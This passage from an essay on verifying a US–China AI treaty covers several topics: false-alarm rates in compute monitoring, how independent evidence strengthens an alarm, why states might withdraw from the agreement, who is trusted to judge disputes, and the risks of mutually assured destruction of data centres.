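A country with 16 data centres, each reporting every two weeks, would produce about 21 of these false alarms a year even if it never cheated. That would be more than the 20 challenge inspections in MIRI's draft, so the query stage has to resolve most alarms without a visit.

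Harack and colleagues recommend combining methods because each is imperfect. Suppose a second source of evidence has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it. The table shows the chance of a breach after different results.

| Evidence | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 1% |
| One alarm | 16% |
| Two independent alarms | 78% |
| Three independent alarms | 99% |
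| One alarm, but the second source finds nothing | 1% |

Corroborating evidence must be independent of the first alarm. If a software update that set off the first alarm had a 50 percent chance of setting off the second, two alarms would raise the chance of a breach to only 27 percent. Two sensors on the same chips might often fail together like this. An informant's report or a record of missing chips would be better corroboration, if neither the informant nor the analyst had heard about the alarm.

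Waiting for two alarms would miss more breaches but deter cheating about as well. With one alarm, a cheater faces punishment in 95 percent of periods and an honest party in 5 percent. With two, the figures are 90.25 percent and 0.25 percent. Cheating raises the chance of punishment by 90 percentage points either way, but honest parties are punished far less often when two alarms are required. A commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* makes the related point that the threat of detection deters cheating only if a flag really means that someone cheated.

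Even if both governments accepted the error rates, they might interpret an alarm differently. A government that already thought its rival cheated in 10 percent of periods would conclude from a single alarm that a breach was 68 percent likely. One that assumed 1 percent would put the likelihood at 16 percent. More data can narrow this disagreement, but if they had agreed on a procedure in advance, both sides would also know what to do while they still disagreed.

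### Why a state would stay in the agreement

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can show whether a state broke a rule but gives the state no reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Better sensors would not settle a dispute over whether the United States should keep its lead. The AI 2040 plan would give China access to American methods and time to catch up, which Washington might refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

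Supporters would answer that both countries have an interest in avoiding a dangerous race. Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as an arms control deal under which each country can take the time to make its systems safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners, an assurance that monitoring would provide.

That reply works only while both governments fear dangerous AI more than they fear losing ground to each other. The AI Futures Project member who answered the earlier critique accepted that a country falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal than the leader does. A large change in the two countries' relative positions could therefore weaken one side's reason to stay. According to Friedman, the group's own analysis gives about a 48 percent chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 6 percent a year if the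 risk is constant.

A treaty can discourage withdrawal. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it can still face protective actions afterwards. But a government determined to race to develop advanced AI might refuse to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

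### Trusted judges

The AI 2040 plan aims for "trustless" verification, in which neither side has to take the other's word. Friedman objects that both sides would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

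Better engineering can shorten this list, for example by letting each side repeat computations on its own hardware, but people would still have to judge whether an experiment counts as safety research. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest against limits that depend on how work is classified. It is weaker against a simple cap on chips, although even a cap needs a reliable initial count.

People can also have reasons to ignore good evidence. An official who approved a project may prefer to call an anomaly an accounting error, and a president who has just celebrated a treaty may not want to announce that it is failing. The AI Futures Project imagines several failures like this for its own plan, in which the monitoring works but either regulators defer to companies or leaders underestimate a risk because they want to believe they have succeeded.

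Something similar may have happened in 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that looked like a nuclear test. A White House panel concluded that it probably wasn't one, while many intelligence analysts thought it was. A finding that a friendly state had tested a weapon would have been very awkward for President Carter. The panel's scientists gave technical reasons for their doubts, and the case doesn't prove that politics influenced them. But it shows how easily political motives could influence a finding when the evidence is ambiguous.

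Giving the evidence to more people makes it harder to suppress. Under MIRI's draft, the technical agency must pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. An American official who dismissed an alarm about an American company would know that Chinese analysts had the same data. AI 2040 would go further by letting the public examine the logs. Openness does less to stop a rival from exaggerating a weak case, and public accusations can make it harder for a government to back down.

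### Retaliation and its own false alarms

The strongest incentive in AI 2040 is mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that neither could use them to race. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told 80,000 Hours that the aim is to return roughly to the situation before the deal. Each country might hold a switch that could disable the other's new chips. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed.

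Making data centres deliberately vulnerable gives both governments a reason to comply and to take warnings seriously, which partly answers the objections about incentives and motives. It also makes mistakes far more dangerous. Friedman warns that it could lead to sabotage, a first strike or rapid destruction during a false alarm.

Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear warning signal because radar can detect missiles in flight. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with AI, where the warning might be a judgement that experts disagree about. A government might also use the threat of destroying chips for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, destroying both sides' chips could give China an advantage.

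At the error rates used above, a government that destroyed its rival's data centres after two independent alarms would attack an innocent party more than one time in five. A switch that only suspended the chips would suit evidence this uncertain better, since the other side could turn them back on if the inquiry found nothing. It would also fit the slower approach Friedman prefers, which starts with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse and a third party to settle disputes.
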